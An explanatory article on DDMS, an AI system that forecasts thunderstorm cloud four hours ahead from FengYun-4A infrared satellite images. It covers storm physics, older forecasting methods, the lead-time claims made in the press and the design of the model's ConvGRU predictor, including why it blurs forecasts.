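# DDMS, the AI system that forecasts storms four hours ahead from satellite images

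## Why thunderstorms are hard to forecast hours ahead, and what was announced

DDMS, the Deep Diffusion Model of Satellite Data, is an AI system that forecasts where storm clouds will be over the next four hours. It takes in two hours of infrared images from FengYun-4A, a Chinese geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator and so images the same region continuously. It then produces a map of storm cloud for every 15 minutes of the forecast. The maps cover about 20 million square kilometres across China, Korea, Southeast Asia and the areas around them. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology (Shenzhen), the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and the China Meteorological Administration built it.

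DDMS is a system for nowcasting, which means forecasting the weather minutes to a few hours ahead, mainly from the latest observations. The announcement focused on lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes, which is one way meteorologists judge such forecasts. According to HKUST, accurate forecasts of small, fast-changing storms often reach only 20 minutes to two hours ahead. The university called DDMS the world's first AI system able to forecast thunderstorm development four hours ahead. It also claimed that DDMS improved accuracy by more than 15% over existing systems when forecasts and observations are compared in blocks 48 kilometres wide. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, stressed the system's role in early warning of natural hazards.

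The system was nearly two years old by the time of those headlines. The preprint *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* (2024) first described it publicly on 16 April 2024. The trained model went online on 19 November 2025 as a 349-megabyte download, *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using a deep diffusion model for satellite data* (2025), which shares its title with the journal article. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published that article in December 2025, according to Reuters (Zhou, 2026, *Hong Kong scientists launch AI model to better predict extreme weather*) and China Daily (Wu, 2026, *HKUST-developed AI model 'able to forecast storms 4 hrs ahead'*). The trade magazine Meteorological Technology International carried the China Meteorological Administration's announcement on 6 January 2026, and HKUST held its own briefing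 on 28 January.

The China Meteorological Administration and HKUST credit the work differently. The administration's *Satellite Data powers new breakthroughs in weather forecasting research* puts Wang Jingsong of the National Satellite Meteorological Center first, with the universities as collaborators. HKUST says the team was led by Su Hui, its professor of civil and environmental engineering, with Dai Kuai, a postdoctoral fellow in the same department, as first author. The preprint lists nobody at HKUST, which suggests that the university joined after a first version existed. Besides Su, Dai and Wang, HKUST names Li Xutao, Ye Yunming and Yu Demin of the Harbin Institute, Xian Di and Qin Danyu of the satellite center, and Fang Junying of the administration's Institute of Tropical and Marine Meteorology in Guangzhou.

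### How a thunderstorm grows and decays

Convection here means the rapid rise of warm, moist air that builds thunderstorms and downpours, and the clouds it forms are called convective clouds. It starts when something pushes moist air near the ground upward: hot land under the sun, a hillside, a sea breeze, or cold air flowing out of another storm. Rising air expands, which cools it by about 10 °C per kilometre. At some height it can no longer hold all its water as vapour, and droplets condense.

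Condensing water vapour releases about 2,500 joules of heat per gram, enough to warm a kilogram of air by roughly 2.5 °C. Once condensation begins, the rising air cools more slowly than it did lower down. If the surrounding air is cold enough, the air inside the cloud stays warmer and lighter, so it keeps accelerating upward and draws in more moist air from below. The cloud can grow very quickly. At 10 metres per second, a modest speed for a thunderstorm, air climbs ten kilometres in about 17 minutes.

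The same process ends the storm. Droplets merge and ice particles grow until they are too heavy for the updraft to hold. As they fall, they drag air down with them, and some of the rain evaporates and chills that air. The cold air reaches the ground, spreads out and slides under the warm air that was feeding the storm. Without that supply, the updraft weakens, the rain eases, and the cloud thins into a spreading sheet of ice crystals. A single cell, meaning one updraft and the downdraft it produces, usually goes through all of this in about half an hour to an hour.

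A four-hour forecast can span four or more lifetimes of an ordinary thunderstorm cell. Most cells in the latest satellite image will be gone well before the last forecast map, and many of the cells that matter by then have not yet formed. A method that can only follow existing storms therefore has little useful information that far ahead.

Forecasting storms hours ahead is still possible because they often come in groups. The cold air from one cell lifts the warm air next to it and sets off new cells, so a cluster or line of storms can last for many hours while individual cells form and die out. Some single storms also last longer. When the wind changes strongly with height, the updraft tilts and the rain falls beside it instead of through it, so warm air keeps feeding the storm. According to Meteorological Technology International, the DDMS researchers found that severe convection mostly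 occurs in convective cloud systems or isolated clusters of convective cloud, which the satellite can track from beginning to end. A forecaster can reasonably hope to know four hours ahead which part of a province will lie under a storm cluster, but knowing which street will flood is much harder.

### Three older methods and where they fail

Forecasters had three main tools for this before AI: numerical weather prediction, radar, and extrapolation from recent images.

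Numerical weather prediction forecasts the weather by solving the physical equations of the atmosphere on a computer. The program divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, starts from an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in each one, and calculates how these change over a series of short time steps. Weather services use this method to forecast the rest of the week, but it works much less well for a storm that is about to form over a particular valley.

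One reason thunderstorms are hard to forecast hours ahead is that the computation takes time, during which the storm keeps developing. Representing a thunderstorm requires a fine grid, and halving the horizontal spacing gives four times as many boxes and requires time steps half as long, so the amount of computation rises about eightfold. *Nowcast3D* (2025), a paper on a radar-based AI system, describes numerical prediction as too slow and too coarse for fast convection. Faster computation helps with this part of the problem. Sidik (2025), in *Storm prediction gets 10 times faster thanks to AI*, reported on WoFSCast, an AI version of a physics-based storm forecasting system that runs at least ten times as fast as the original.

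Speed does not improve the starting data, though. Most weather balloon stations launch twice a day, and they are hundreds of kilometres apart. Satellites and aircraft fill some of the gaps, but estimates of humidity in the lowest kilometre of air over a given district at a given time are often little better than informed guesses, and that humidity can determine whether a cloud grows into a storm.

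Forecasts are also limited by chaos, the tendency of small differences in the starting state to grow until they change the outcome. Errors at the scale of a single thunderstorm grow especially fast. If a model starts with slightly too little moisture in one place, it may have no storm there an hour or so later, and so lack the cold outflow that would have set off the next one. HKUST gives the same three reasons for the weakness of numerical prediction: heavy computation, gaps in the observations, and sensitivity to chaos. The review *Deep learning techniques for extreme rainfall prediction* also concludes that numerical prediction alone cannot adequately capture rapidly evolving storms. Forecasters using a numerical model can correctly predict afternoon storms over Guangdong but still get the hour and the county wrong.

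Ground-based radar sends out pulses of microwaves and measures the echoes from raindrops, hail and ice crystals. Forecasters use the echoes to estimate how much water is in the air and where it is moving. But an echo's strength depends overwhelmingly on the size of the drops. For drops much smaller than the wavelength, it is proportional to the sixth power of the diameter. A cloud droplet a hundredth as wide as a 2-millimetre raindrop holds a millionth of the water but returns only a million-millionth of the echo. The same amount of water is therefore a million times fainter on radar as cloud than as rain.

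This is the physical basis for Su Hui's argument in *Unclouding the rainfall mystery* (Wu, 2026) that radar does not truly forecast storms, because it detects them only after raindrops or ice crystals have formed. The argument somewhat understates radar's usefulness, since forecasters have long used it to predict where rain will go next. But by the time a storm cell appears on radar, a good part of its short life may be over.

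Radar also has blind spots. Hills block the beam, and because the Earth curves, a beam that leaves the antenna half a degree above the horizontal is about 4 kilometres up after 200 kilometres and passes over whatever is happening underneath. Ground stations cover only a strip of sea along the coast, but many of the region's storms arrive from the sea. At the January briefing that Wu reported, Dai Kuai added that the make-up of the precipitation disturbs the signal. Melting snow, for example, returns a much stronger echo than the same water would as rain.

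A satellite avoids most of this because it looks down on the cloud itself. It measures infrared radiation, which gives a temperature. Over thick cloud, that temperature is close to that of the cloud top, so a cloud that is growing taller appears as a patch that is getting colder, even before any rain falls. HKUST expects this to reveal developing convection "much earlier" than radar, but doesn't say how much earlier. Wu's June article goes further, opening with AI models that detect rainfall signals in clouds hours before the clouds begin to form. Later in the same article, however, Su explains that the useful signal begins when air rises and cloud droplets start to appear.

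Radar measures rain more or less directly, while an infrared image shows only the top of a cloud. Su says the biggest limitation of DDMS is that it cannot forecast specific rainfall amounts as radar can, because these depend on things like the cloud's inner structure.

The third tool is extrapolation. A program compares the last few radar or satellite images, works out the speed and direction of each patch of rain or cloud, and moves the patches ahead accordingly. This takes very little computing and is hard to beat for the next half hour. *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) described it as the typical method of the best operational systems at the time, and noted that it struggles when new storms form. *Self-clustered GAN for precipitation nowcasting* attributes this to the method leaving out condensation, evaporation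 and the rest of the physics of moist air. Extrapolation can move an existing storm, but it cannot start or end one unless the programmer adds a rule for that.

Errors in the predicted motion also grow over time. If a storm travels at 40 kilometres an hour and the program has its direction wrong by 10 degrees, the forecast is 7 kilometres off after one hour and 28 kilometres off after four. By then the original cell has most likely decayed.

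Extrapolation is good at first but deteriorates quickly. Numerical prediction improves relative to extrapolation as the hours pass because it can create and dissolve storms, but it often puts them in the wrong place. Roughly two to six hours ahead, neither method forecasts individual storms well, and the second half of a DDMS forecast falls in that range. A learned model could, in principle, pick up from thousands of past examples how cloud clusters tend to grow, merge, split and fade, without solving the equations of atmospheric physics or assuming that only the clusters' position changes. Whether DDMS does this well at four hours has to be judged from its test results.

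### Where "20 minutes to two hours" comes from

Most reports described the advance as extending forecasts from two hours to four. The two-hour figure did not originally refer to weather forecasting in general.

In the April 2024 preprint, the range of 20 minutes to two hours refers to a small body of earlier AI research on forecasting convection from satellite data. The preprint also gives a lead time of three hours for NowcastNet, an AI system that forecasts rain from radar. People in China's weather services knew that figure well. In *人工智能在气象预报中的突破性进展与科学价值*, a 2025 commentary on AI in weather forecasting, Bi Xinyuan and Dai Kan wrote that NowcastNet had extended forecasts of severe convection from one hour to three. Dai Kan (a different person from Dai Kuai) works at China's National Meteorological Center, which developed NowcastNet with Tsinghua University.

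By January 2026, HKUST and the press were quoting the forecast range without its earlier qualifier. HKUST applied it to accurate forecasts of small, rapidly evolving storms in general, right after discussing the limits of numerical prediction. The Standard's *HKUST develops AI model to warn of severe weather* accordingly presented it as the limit of numerical models. Zhou's report described it simply as the range "now", and Wu's as a "current maximum of two hours".

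That last version, which sets a two-hour maximum, is wrong, or at least needs a definition of "forecast" that nobody supplied. Wu's June article repeats the maximum but also states that Hong Kong can already forecast rainfall amounts from the same kind of small convective downpour relatively accurately, at a specific location, one to three hours ahead. Three hours exceeds the supposed maximum, and forecasting the amount of rain at one location is harder than mapping storm cloud.

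Forecasts lose accuracy gradually as lead time increases, with no cutoff at two hours or any other point. Two hours may sound like a natural limit because some researchers build it into their definitions. Ravuri and colleagues, for instance, define precipitation nowcasting as high-resolution forecasting up to two hours ahead, but this sets the scope of a field rather than measuring how far ahead anyone can forecast. Any of the older methods can produce a map for four hours from now, and a numerical model can produce one for days ahead. A claim about "accurate" forecasts up to some hour therefore depends on how much error the speaker will accept.

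The evidence supports a narrower claim than the headlines made. DDMS forecasts convection four hours ahead, double the two hours of earlier AI forecasts from satellite images. Its lead time is only one hour longer than NowcastNet's, and the two are not directly comparable because NowcastNet forecasts rain while DDMS forecasts cloud.

### From satellite images to forecast

DDMS first feeds two hours of infrared images into the predictor, a neural network (a program that learns its task from examples) that produces one best guess of the images for the next four hours. The Standard calls this branch deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same guess. A second branch, the diffusion stage, handles the part of cloud development that looks random, which a single guess cannot capture. It uses a diffusion model, the type of generative model behind many AI image generators. During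 training, the researchers add noise to satellite data and the model learns to remove it step by step. In use, the model starts from noise and works towards a realistic correction to the predictor's images.

At this point, the system has produced a sequence of forecast satellite images that give a temperature at every pixel but don't show which cold patches are thunderstorms. Another network then marks the pixels that belong to convective cloud. The forecast consists of 16 maps of these marked pixels at 15-minute intervals.

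## What the satellite measures and what the model is given

All of DDMS's input images come from FengYun-4A, a satellite China launched in December 2016. It orbits 35,786 kilometres above the equator, where one orbit takes as long as one turn of the Earth. According to *Satellite*, an entry in the World Meteorological Organization's database, it moved to about 105°E, roughly the longitude of Chengdu, in April 2018 and stayed there until 2024. The team trained DDMS on images from 2018 to 2021, so nearly all of them show the region from that position.

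China's older geostationary satellites, the FengYun-2 series, spun to stay steady and could observe the Earth only about 5% of the time. FengYun-4A holds a fixed orientation, so it can observe the Earth more than 85% of the time, according to the National Satellite Meteorological Center's *Introduction of FY-4*. It takes 15 minutes instead of 30 to image the full disk, the whole face of the Earth visible from the satellite.

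The camera is the Advanced Geostationary Radiation Imager (AGRI), which scans the Earth in east–west strips, stepping from south to north. It records 14 bands, each a narrow range of wavelengths. The National Satellite Meteorological Center's *FY4A instrument* lists six bands of visible and near-infrared light, two in the mid-wave infrared, two that water vapour strongly absorbs, and four in the long-wave infrared. DDMS uses only band 12, which runs from 10.3 to 11.3 micrometres and has a nominal pixel width of 4 kilometres.

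Air absorbs little radiation at band 12's wavelengths, so most of what leaves the ground or a cloud top in that band reaches the satellite. The band also works at night, unlike visible-light bands. Dai, Su and colleagues (2026) chose it for a related dataset in *Efficient Forecasting of Geostationary Infrared Brightness Temperature Sequences* because its observations are stable and because American and Japanese satellites carry a very similar band.

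### From radiation to temperature

Everything gives off infrared radiation, and warmer things give off more. Planck's law states exactly how much a perfect emitter sends out at each wavelength and temperature. Solving it for temperature at 10.8 micrometres, the centre of the band, gives

T = 1332 / ln(1 + 811 / L)

where T is in kelvin and L is the radiance, the strength of the radiation arriving from one direction (in watts per square metre, per steradian, per micrometre). The result is the brightness temperature. A radiance of 9.7 corresponds to 300 K, or 27 °C, which is typical of warm ground. A radiance of 1.43 corresponds to 210 K, or −63 °C, which is typical of the top of a tall storm. The warm ground sends out nearly seven times as much radiation as the storm top.

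Storm tops are cold because they are high, and air temperature falls by about 6.5 °C per kilometre on average up to the height where most storms stop growing. At that rate, a cloud top 5 kilometres above ground at 30 °C is at about −3 °C, and one at 14 kilometres is at about −61 °C.

The conversion treats the cloud as a perfect emitter. Thick cloud comes close to that, but thin ice cloud lets through some radiation from the warmer ground or cloud beneath. Thin ice cloud at −55 °C can therefore appear in the image to be at −20 °C, and nothing in a single pixel distinguishes it from thick cloud that really is that warm.

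Instrument noise matters much less. The National Satellite Meteorological Center specifies it as at most 0.2 K for a scene at 300 K. The same radiance error has a larger effect on the measured temperature of a colder scene, about 0.7 K at 210 K, but that is still tiny compared with the cooling of a growing storm.

### Why a satellite can detect growth first

The DDMS team's main argument for using satellites is that they can reveal a growing storm before radar does. A dense water cloud blocks radiation at 10.8 micrometres within a few tens of metres, even when its droplets are far too small for weather radar to detect. The satellite therefore detects cooling as soon as the cloud top climbs.

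Suppose the top of a young storm rises at 5 metres per second. In the 15 minutes between two images, it rises 4.5 kilometres and cools by about 29 °C, which is about forty times the noise. But at that speed a harmless cloud can reach full height within two or three images, so DDMS may receive very few images of its growth.

A storm's earliest growth is the hardest to see. A new cloud 2 kilometres across fills only a fifth of a 4-kilometre pixel. If the cloud top is at 7 °C and the ground around it is at 30 °C, the pixel's measured temperature falls by only about 4 °C, a drop that passing thin cloud can also cause.

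Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAG-Net*, measured how much infrared data adds to radar. They trained one version of a forecasting network on radar alone and another on radar plus FengYun-4A infrared data, then tested both on severe storms over southeastern China in 2023. Their main measure was the critical success index (CSI), the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. It ranges from 0, for no hits, to 1, for a perfect forecast.

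The infrared data helped most before a new radar core (a patch of strong echo) had appeared. In these cases, the radar-only version scored 0.058 for forecasts 90 minutes ahead, and adding infrared nearly doubled the score to 0.113. Where a core already existed, the gain was about 10 to 15%.

That does support the team's argument, though a score of 0.113 is still very low. The estimate rests on just 111 storm tracks, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.014 to 0.097. Chen and colleagues also looked for new cores only inside clouds already colder than 240 K (−33 °C) and larger than 200 square kilometres, so their result doesn't show whether a satellite helps with a storm that grows out of a clear sky, which is the case one would expect the early-detection argument to be about.

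The satellite's other advantage is that it covers places radar misses. Afzali Gorooh, Delle Monache and colleagues (2026) write in *Deterministic nowcasting of geostationary satellite infrared brightness temperature* that satellite images are especially valuable in regions with sparse ground networks.

### What one infrared band hides

Because an infrared image shows only cloud tops, two storms that look equally cold can drop very different amounts of water. *MAGPIE-Net* (2026) describes a system that uses several AGRI bands to warn of heavy rain near weather stations, and it treats no single band as a direct indicator of rain at the surface. AIRCAS's *New Satellite Algorithm Boosts Real-Time Extreme Rainfall Monitoring from FY-4B Satellite*, about a rainfall algorithm for the newer FengYun-4B satellite, lists limited information about what lies beneath cloud tops among the field's persistent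 problems.

The moist air that feeds a storm is mostly invisible too. Water vapour absorbs little of the radiation in band 12, so the band gives a clear view of cloud tops but little information about humidity. A program can infer wind from the movement of clouds, but only where there are clouds and only at their height. DDMS is given only satellite images. SATcast, the system in *Skillful Nowcasting of Convective Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model* (2025), fills in some of the missing information by combining FengYun-4A images with forecasts from FuXi, an AI weather model.

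The other AGRI bands may not have helped much. When Chen and colleagues added band 12 alone to radar, the average CSI for the strongest echoes rose from 0.252 to 0.265. Adding a water-vapour band raised it to 0.277, but a version with nine inputs derived from five bands reached only 0.274. Radar already showed the rain in that test, so the extra bands might matter more to a system without radar.

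The hardest part of reading a band 12 image is telling a storm's core from the cloud it leaves behind. This cloud, called an anvil, is a sheet of ice crystals that spreads from the top of the storm and can grow much wider than the updraft. At 30 centimetres per second, the crystals take almost an hour to fall one kilometre, so a thick anvil can stay very cold long after the updraft has died and the heavy rain has stopped.

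A strict temperature limit on band 12 alone, such as the 210 K threshold the DDMS team uses to identify storm cloud, removes much of the warmer anvil but can't separate an active updraft from equally cold ice left behind by an earlier one. Chen and colleagues handled this by outlining cold clouds in the infrared and then using radar to look for the cores inside them. The difference between bands 12 and 13 also helps to pick out thin ice cloud.

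### How the team prepared the training data

FengYun-4A scans the region around China every 4 to 6 minutes and the full disk every 15. According to *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite*, the DDMS team used both kinds of scan and arranged the images into sequences of 24 frames at 15-minute intervals. The first eight frames are the "two hours" of input, although the first and last are 105 minutes apart. The other 16 show what happened over the next four hours, and training adjusts the network to bring its forecasts closer to them.

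Dai and colleagues arranged their frames in the same way and converted each temperature to a shade of grey from 0 to 255, with higher values for colder pixels. If the scale spans 140 degrees, each step is a little over half a degree, so rounding adds no more error than the instrument's noise does at a storm top.

The DDMS team then cut out squares of 256 × 256 pixels, nominally 1,024 kilometres on each side. Smaller images need much less memory, which matters when a network has to process 24 at once. This gave the team 441,895 training sequences from 2018 to 2021. They kept the data from 2022 and 2023 for testing.

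The 441,895 training sequences contain much less independent weather than their number suggests. Ten of these squares fit side by side in the full forecast image, and about four sequences fit end to end in a day, so four years of that area would yield about 58,000 sequences without overlap. If the squares all came from that area, the average piece of weather appears in seven or eight sequences. This overlap does no harm in training, since a storm near the edge of one square may be in the middle of another.

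### Why a network trained on small squares can forecast a whole region

The finished system works on an image of 1,280 × 730 pixels, about 14 times the area of the squares it was trained on. It can do this because the network is fully convolutional, meaning that it consists of small filters that slide across the image. A simple filter takes a pixel and its eight neighbours, multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then repeats this at the next pixel with the same nine weights.

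A larger image needs no new weights because the same filter is applied at more positions. A network that connected every input pixel directly to every output pixel would need about 4.3 billion weights for a single 256 × 256 image, and those weights could not be used for an image of another size.

The larger image also reduces a problem that arises in training. A storm moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 160 kilometres, or 40 pixels, in four hours, so the forecast for any pixel closer than that to an edge may depend on weather outside the image. Just over half of the pixels in a training square lie that close to an edge, compared with about 17% in the full image.

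DDMS applies the same filters, and so the same rules, everywhere. This is a drawback because mountains, coasts and the time of day strongly affect where and when storms form, and DDMS is given neither a map of mountains and coasts nor the time. It can infer some of this from the images, since cloud-free land is warmer in the afternoon than at night and changes temperature much faster than the sea. It can't do this where a wide sheet of cloud hides the surface.

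### Does the image cover 20 million square kilometres?

The team states that the image covers 20 million square kilometres. Its 1,280 × 730 pixels would cover 14.95 million if each were a square 4 kilometres wide. But a pixel is that size only directly below the satellite, on the equator. Further north, the satellite views the ground at a slant, so each pixel covers a longer strip.

On the satellite's meridian, a pixel covers about 1.1 times its nominal area at 20°N, 1.4 times at 35°N and 2.1 times at 50°N. At 35°N, it measures 5.5 kilometres from north to south and 4.1 from east to west. An average factor of 1.34 would account for the discrepancy.

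The preprint doesn't give the corners of the image, so checking the stated area means assuming a position. An image centred on 105°E and spanning 10°N to about 41°N along that meridian would include most of China, Korea and much of Southeast Asia. Its pixels would average 1.32 times their nominal area and cover about 19.7 million square kilometres in total. Moving the image south or north would give a total between about 17 and 22 million. The stated area is therefore sound if the team kept the satellite's original pixels. If they first redrew the images on a regular grid of 0.04 degrees of latitude and longitude, the same number of pixels north of the equator would cover less than 18 million.

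Pixel growth also affects what the accuracy figures mean. The 48-kilometre blocks in HKUST's announcement are 12 pixels wide, but at 35°N, 12 of the satellite's original pixels span about 66 kilometres from north to south. The slanted view also shifts tall clouds. In an uncorrected image, a storm top 14 kilometres above a town at 35°N appears about 12 kilometres too far north. That hardly matters on a regional map but could put the storm over the wrong town.

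Some researchers give their models the information needed to allow for this. The network in *Image-based retrieval of all-day cloud physical parameters for FY4A/AGRI* (2024), for example, received each pixel's viewing angle along with the temperatures. DDMS receives only the temperatures. Its satellite, FengYun-4A, has been at 123.5°E since February 2025, where it views Korea less obliquely and western China more obliquely than it did from its position during the training years.

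## The first forecast, and why it blurs

The first stage of DDMS, the predictor, is a convolutional gated recurrent unit (ConvGRU). *Delving Deeper into Convolutional Networks for Learning Video Representations* (Ballas, Yao and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design to recognise human actions in video and write captions. *Deep Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2017) tried it on radar images from Hong Kong, where every neural network tested, including ConvGRU, beat the extrapolation methods. The design was more than eight years old when the DDMS preprint appeared, so the predictor isn't the new part of the system. The later stages build on its forecast, including its mistakes.

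### How the network remembers

A single infrared image can't show whether a cloud at 230 K is growing or collapsing, so the network also needs earlier images. A recurrent network reads the images in order and carries forward a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at each image. In a ConvGRU, the hidden state is a stack of grids, called channels, laid out like the image, so every location has its own list of numbers. Training determines what the numbers represent. One channel might respond to falling temperature and another to the edge of a cloud, but the channels may not have such clear meanings.

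According to *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite*, the predictor updates its hidden state with the same four equations that Ballas and colleagues used:

z_t = σ(W_z ∗ x_t + U_z ∗ h_{t−1})

r_t = σ(W_r ∗ x_t + U_r ∗ h_{t−1})

h̃_t = tanh(W ∗ x_t + U ∗ (r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}))

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

Here x_t is the input for frame t, which comes from the satellite image or from the layer below. The hidden state from the previous frame is h_{t−1}, and the new one is h_t. The network first computes h̃_t, a candidate for the new state. The update gate z_t and the reset gate r_t are grids of numbers between 0 and 1. Each W and U is a set of learned filters, and ∗ means sliding them across a grid. ⊙ means multiplying two grids number by number. σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh does the same for the range from −1 to 1.

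The update gate controls how much of the old state the network replaces. Suppose the old value at a location is 0.8 and the candidate is 0.2. With the gate at 0.1, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, close to the old one. With the gate at 0.9, it is 0.26. After eight frames, 43% of the original value remains if the gate stays at 0.1, but only 0.4% remains if it stays at 0.5. Some channels can therefore track slow changes, such as the drift of a cloud cluster, while others track fast ones.

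The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. When it is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the new frame, as if the sequence had just begun at that spot. That could help where a new storm breaks through the remains of an old one. (Anyone comparing the papers should know that Shi and colleagues define the update gate the other way round, so that 1 keeps the old state.)

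The filters are the same sliding kind that lets DDMS work on images larger than its training squares. They suit video because the same local patterns recur all over an image and a patch rarely moves far between frames. They also keep the network small. Each ConvGRU layer needs six sets of filters, one for each W and U. With 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels in both the input and the hidden state, a layer has about 221,000 weights.

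Shi and colleagues point out that a ConvGRU's fixed filter combines the same neighbours in the same way everywhere. This works well when a whole field of cloud drifts east, but in a rotating storm system the cloud moves north on one side and south on the other, and an anvil spreads outward in all directions. A ConvGRU can learn such motion, but only inefficiently. Their alternative, TrajGRU, determines which neighbours to use for each location. On synthetic videos of moving digits, its squared error was 13% lower than that of a ConvGRU with the same number of weights. The DDMS team used the simpler ConvGRU.

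### Encoder, decoder and skip connections

The predictor has ConvGRU layers with 64, 128, 192 and 256 channels, arranged as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reduces the image to coarser and coarser grids, and the decoder enlarges these into a forecast image.

The coarse grids let the network follow fast-moving cloud. A storm travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres between frames, or two and a half pixels, but a 3 × 3 filter reaches only one pixel to each side. If each level of the encoder halves the resolution, a grid cell on the fourth level is 32 kilometres wide and the same filter spans 96 kilometres, which easily covers the storm's movement between frames.

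Coarse grids lose detail, though, and the decoder can't locate the edge of a cloud within a 32-kilometre cell. Skip connections deal with this by passing the encoder's finer grids directly to the decoder. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) lists such connections among the ways to preserve fine detail. But skip connections can only pass on detail in the input frame, and for most of a DDMS forecast the input frame is itself a forecast.

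### Sixteen steps without a new observation

*Deep learning for precipitation nowcasting* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that networks of this type work through a sequence one frame at a time. The DDMS predictor reads the eight observed images and forecasts the image 15 minutes ahead. It then uses that forecast as input for the next frame, and repeats the process until it has forecast 16 frames. The last frame therefore depends on 15 earlier forecasts.

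Any mistake in one frame becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that each step adds an error of 1 K and enlarges the existing error by 10%. After 16 steps the error is 36 K, compared with 16 K if the errors simply added up. Real errors partly cancel, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for DDMS. But the team acknowledges that recurrent models accumulate error. *Improving Nowcasting of Intense Convective Precipitation by Incorporating Dual-Polarization Radar Variables* (Cai, Huang and Liu, 2024) describes the same problem in rain forecasting.

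Mathieu and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame of a video from four real frames, then fed its forecast back in to predict the frame after that. Their scores for the moving parts of the picture imply that the squared error roughly tripled from the first forecast frame to the second. When they instead used the last real frame as the forecast for both, the error grew only about 1.7 times, and by the second frame it was lower than the network's.

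That network had trained only on real frames, so its own slightly wrong output was unfamiliar input. The DDMS team avoids this mismatch by also feeding forecast frames back during training, so the predictor can learn to compensate for its habitual errors. Shi and colleagues instead give the forecasting half of their network only hidden states and no images. Neither approach can supply information missing from the observations, such as the humidity under a clear sky.

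### Why the best guess can leave out the storm

Accumulated error explains only part of the blur. The rest comes from the training objective. The DDMS team trained the predictor to minimise the mean absolute error, which is the size of the difference between forecast and observation at each pixel, averaged over all pixels and all 16 frames. For one training sequence, this average covers about a million values.

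Imagine a pixel for which the past two hours of images leave two possibilities: a 40% chance of a storm top at 200 K and a 60% chance of clear sky at 280 K. The network must give a single temperature, f. For any value between the two, the expected absolute error is

0.4 × (f − 200) + 0.6 × (280 − f) = 88 − 0.2f

This gets smaller all the way up to 280 K. The table compares three possible forecasts and also shows the squared error, the other common training target.

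| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 K (storm) | 48 K | 3,840 K² |
| 248 K (the average) | 38.4 K | 1,536 K² |
| 280 K (clear sky) | 32 K | 2,560 K² |

Forecasting clear sky gives the lowest expected absolute error, so a storm with a 40% chance disappears from the map. The lowest expected squared error comes from forecasting 248 K, the temperature of a mid-level cloud, which matches neither outcome. In general, the average of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, and the median, the value with half of the probability on either side, minimises expected absolute error.

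In this two-outcome case, the absolute-error forecast switches from clear sky to a full-strength storm once the chance of a storm passes 50%. It can therefore leave out a storm that is certain to exist if the storm's position is too uncertain. For example, suppose a storm 40 kilometres wide is moving along a line, and its centre is equally likely to be anywhere within 30 kilometres of the expected position. The pixel at the expected position has a 67% chance of lying under the storm, so the best forecast shows a storm there. If the uncertainty grows to 50 kilometres either way, no pixel has more than a 40% chance, and the best forecast is clear sky everywhere. The forecast shows a storm of the right width until the uncertainty reaches 40 kilometres either way, after which it shows no storm.

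Training penalises the network twice for forecasting a storm in entirely the wrong place, once where it put the storm and once where the storm really was. Leaving the storm out brings only one penalty. A human forecaster would probably prefer the misplaced storm, because a warning that is 50 kilometres out is usually more useful than none.

The example so far would give maps with hard edges and missing storms. The forecast blurs because real clouds can have any temperature in between. If five equally likely outcomes put a pixel at 200, 210, 240, 265 and 280 K, the median is 240 K, which is too warm to count as storm cloud under the team's 210 K threshold. A little further out, where more outcomes are warm, the median might be 260 K, and beyond that 275 K, so the forecast fades out gradually even though each possible cloud has a sharp edge.

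Mathieu and colleagues argue that training on absolute error reduces this blur but doesn't remove it. In their tests on 378 videos, the network trained on absolute error scored 24.8 on a logarithmic sharpness scale for the first forecast frame, only slightly higher than the 24.7 scored by the network trained on squared error.

One remedy is to make errors in severe weather count for more. Shi and colleagues weighted their training targets towards heavy rain and found this essential for good results at high rain rates. If errors count double whenever the storm occurs, the 40% storm in the example outweighs the 60% chance of clear sky, and the best forecast becomes 200 K. But the network would then forecast a full storm wherever the chance exceeded one in three, which would cause false alarms. The DDMS team instead uses the diffusion stage to correct the blur.

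### How the blur grows with lead time

Uncertainty grows with every hour, so the blur should too, and researchers see this in many systems. *PostCast* (2024), a paper on sharpening blurred rain forecasts, shows that forecasts from an existing network called EarthFormer become blurrier and their extremes weaken as lead time grows. The amount of blur also varies between networks. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues, 2026) states that the blur erases the intense cores of storms, and that skill at the heaviest rain rates falls towards zero at longer lead times. *Just Weather Scoring* (Wiese, Schusterbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives this blurring as the reason the field moved to generative models.

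The blur can also mislead forecasters. *Distributed Deep Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2019) notes that it lowers the average error but can make small storms seem to fade, which a forecaster may mistake for real decay. The confusion could be worse in infrared images, because a storm cloud warms and spreads out as it dies. If a patch warms from 205 K to 235 K over two hours of forecast, the storm may be weakening, or the network may only be failing to predict it accurately.

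Blurred forecast images can still be useful. *Snow or rain?* forecast infrared images from FengYun-4B and fed them to a program that detects rain and snow. The images were moderately blurred at three hours, but cloud structures remained recognisable. The critical success index fell only from 0.29 at one hour to 0.27 at three for rain, and from 0.15 to 0.14 for snow. The paper suggests that smoothing may have helped with snow by producing more hits. But snow often falls from broad sheets of cloud, so this result offers little reassurance about thunderstorms, which are small and whose detection depends on the coldest pixels.

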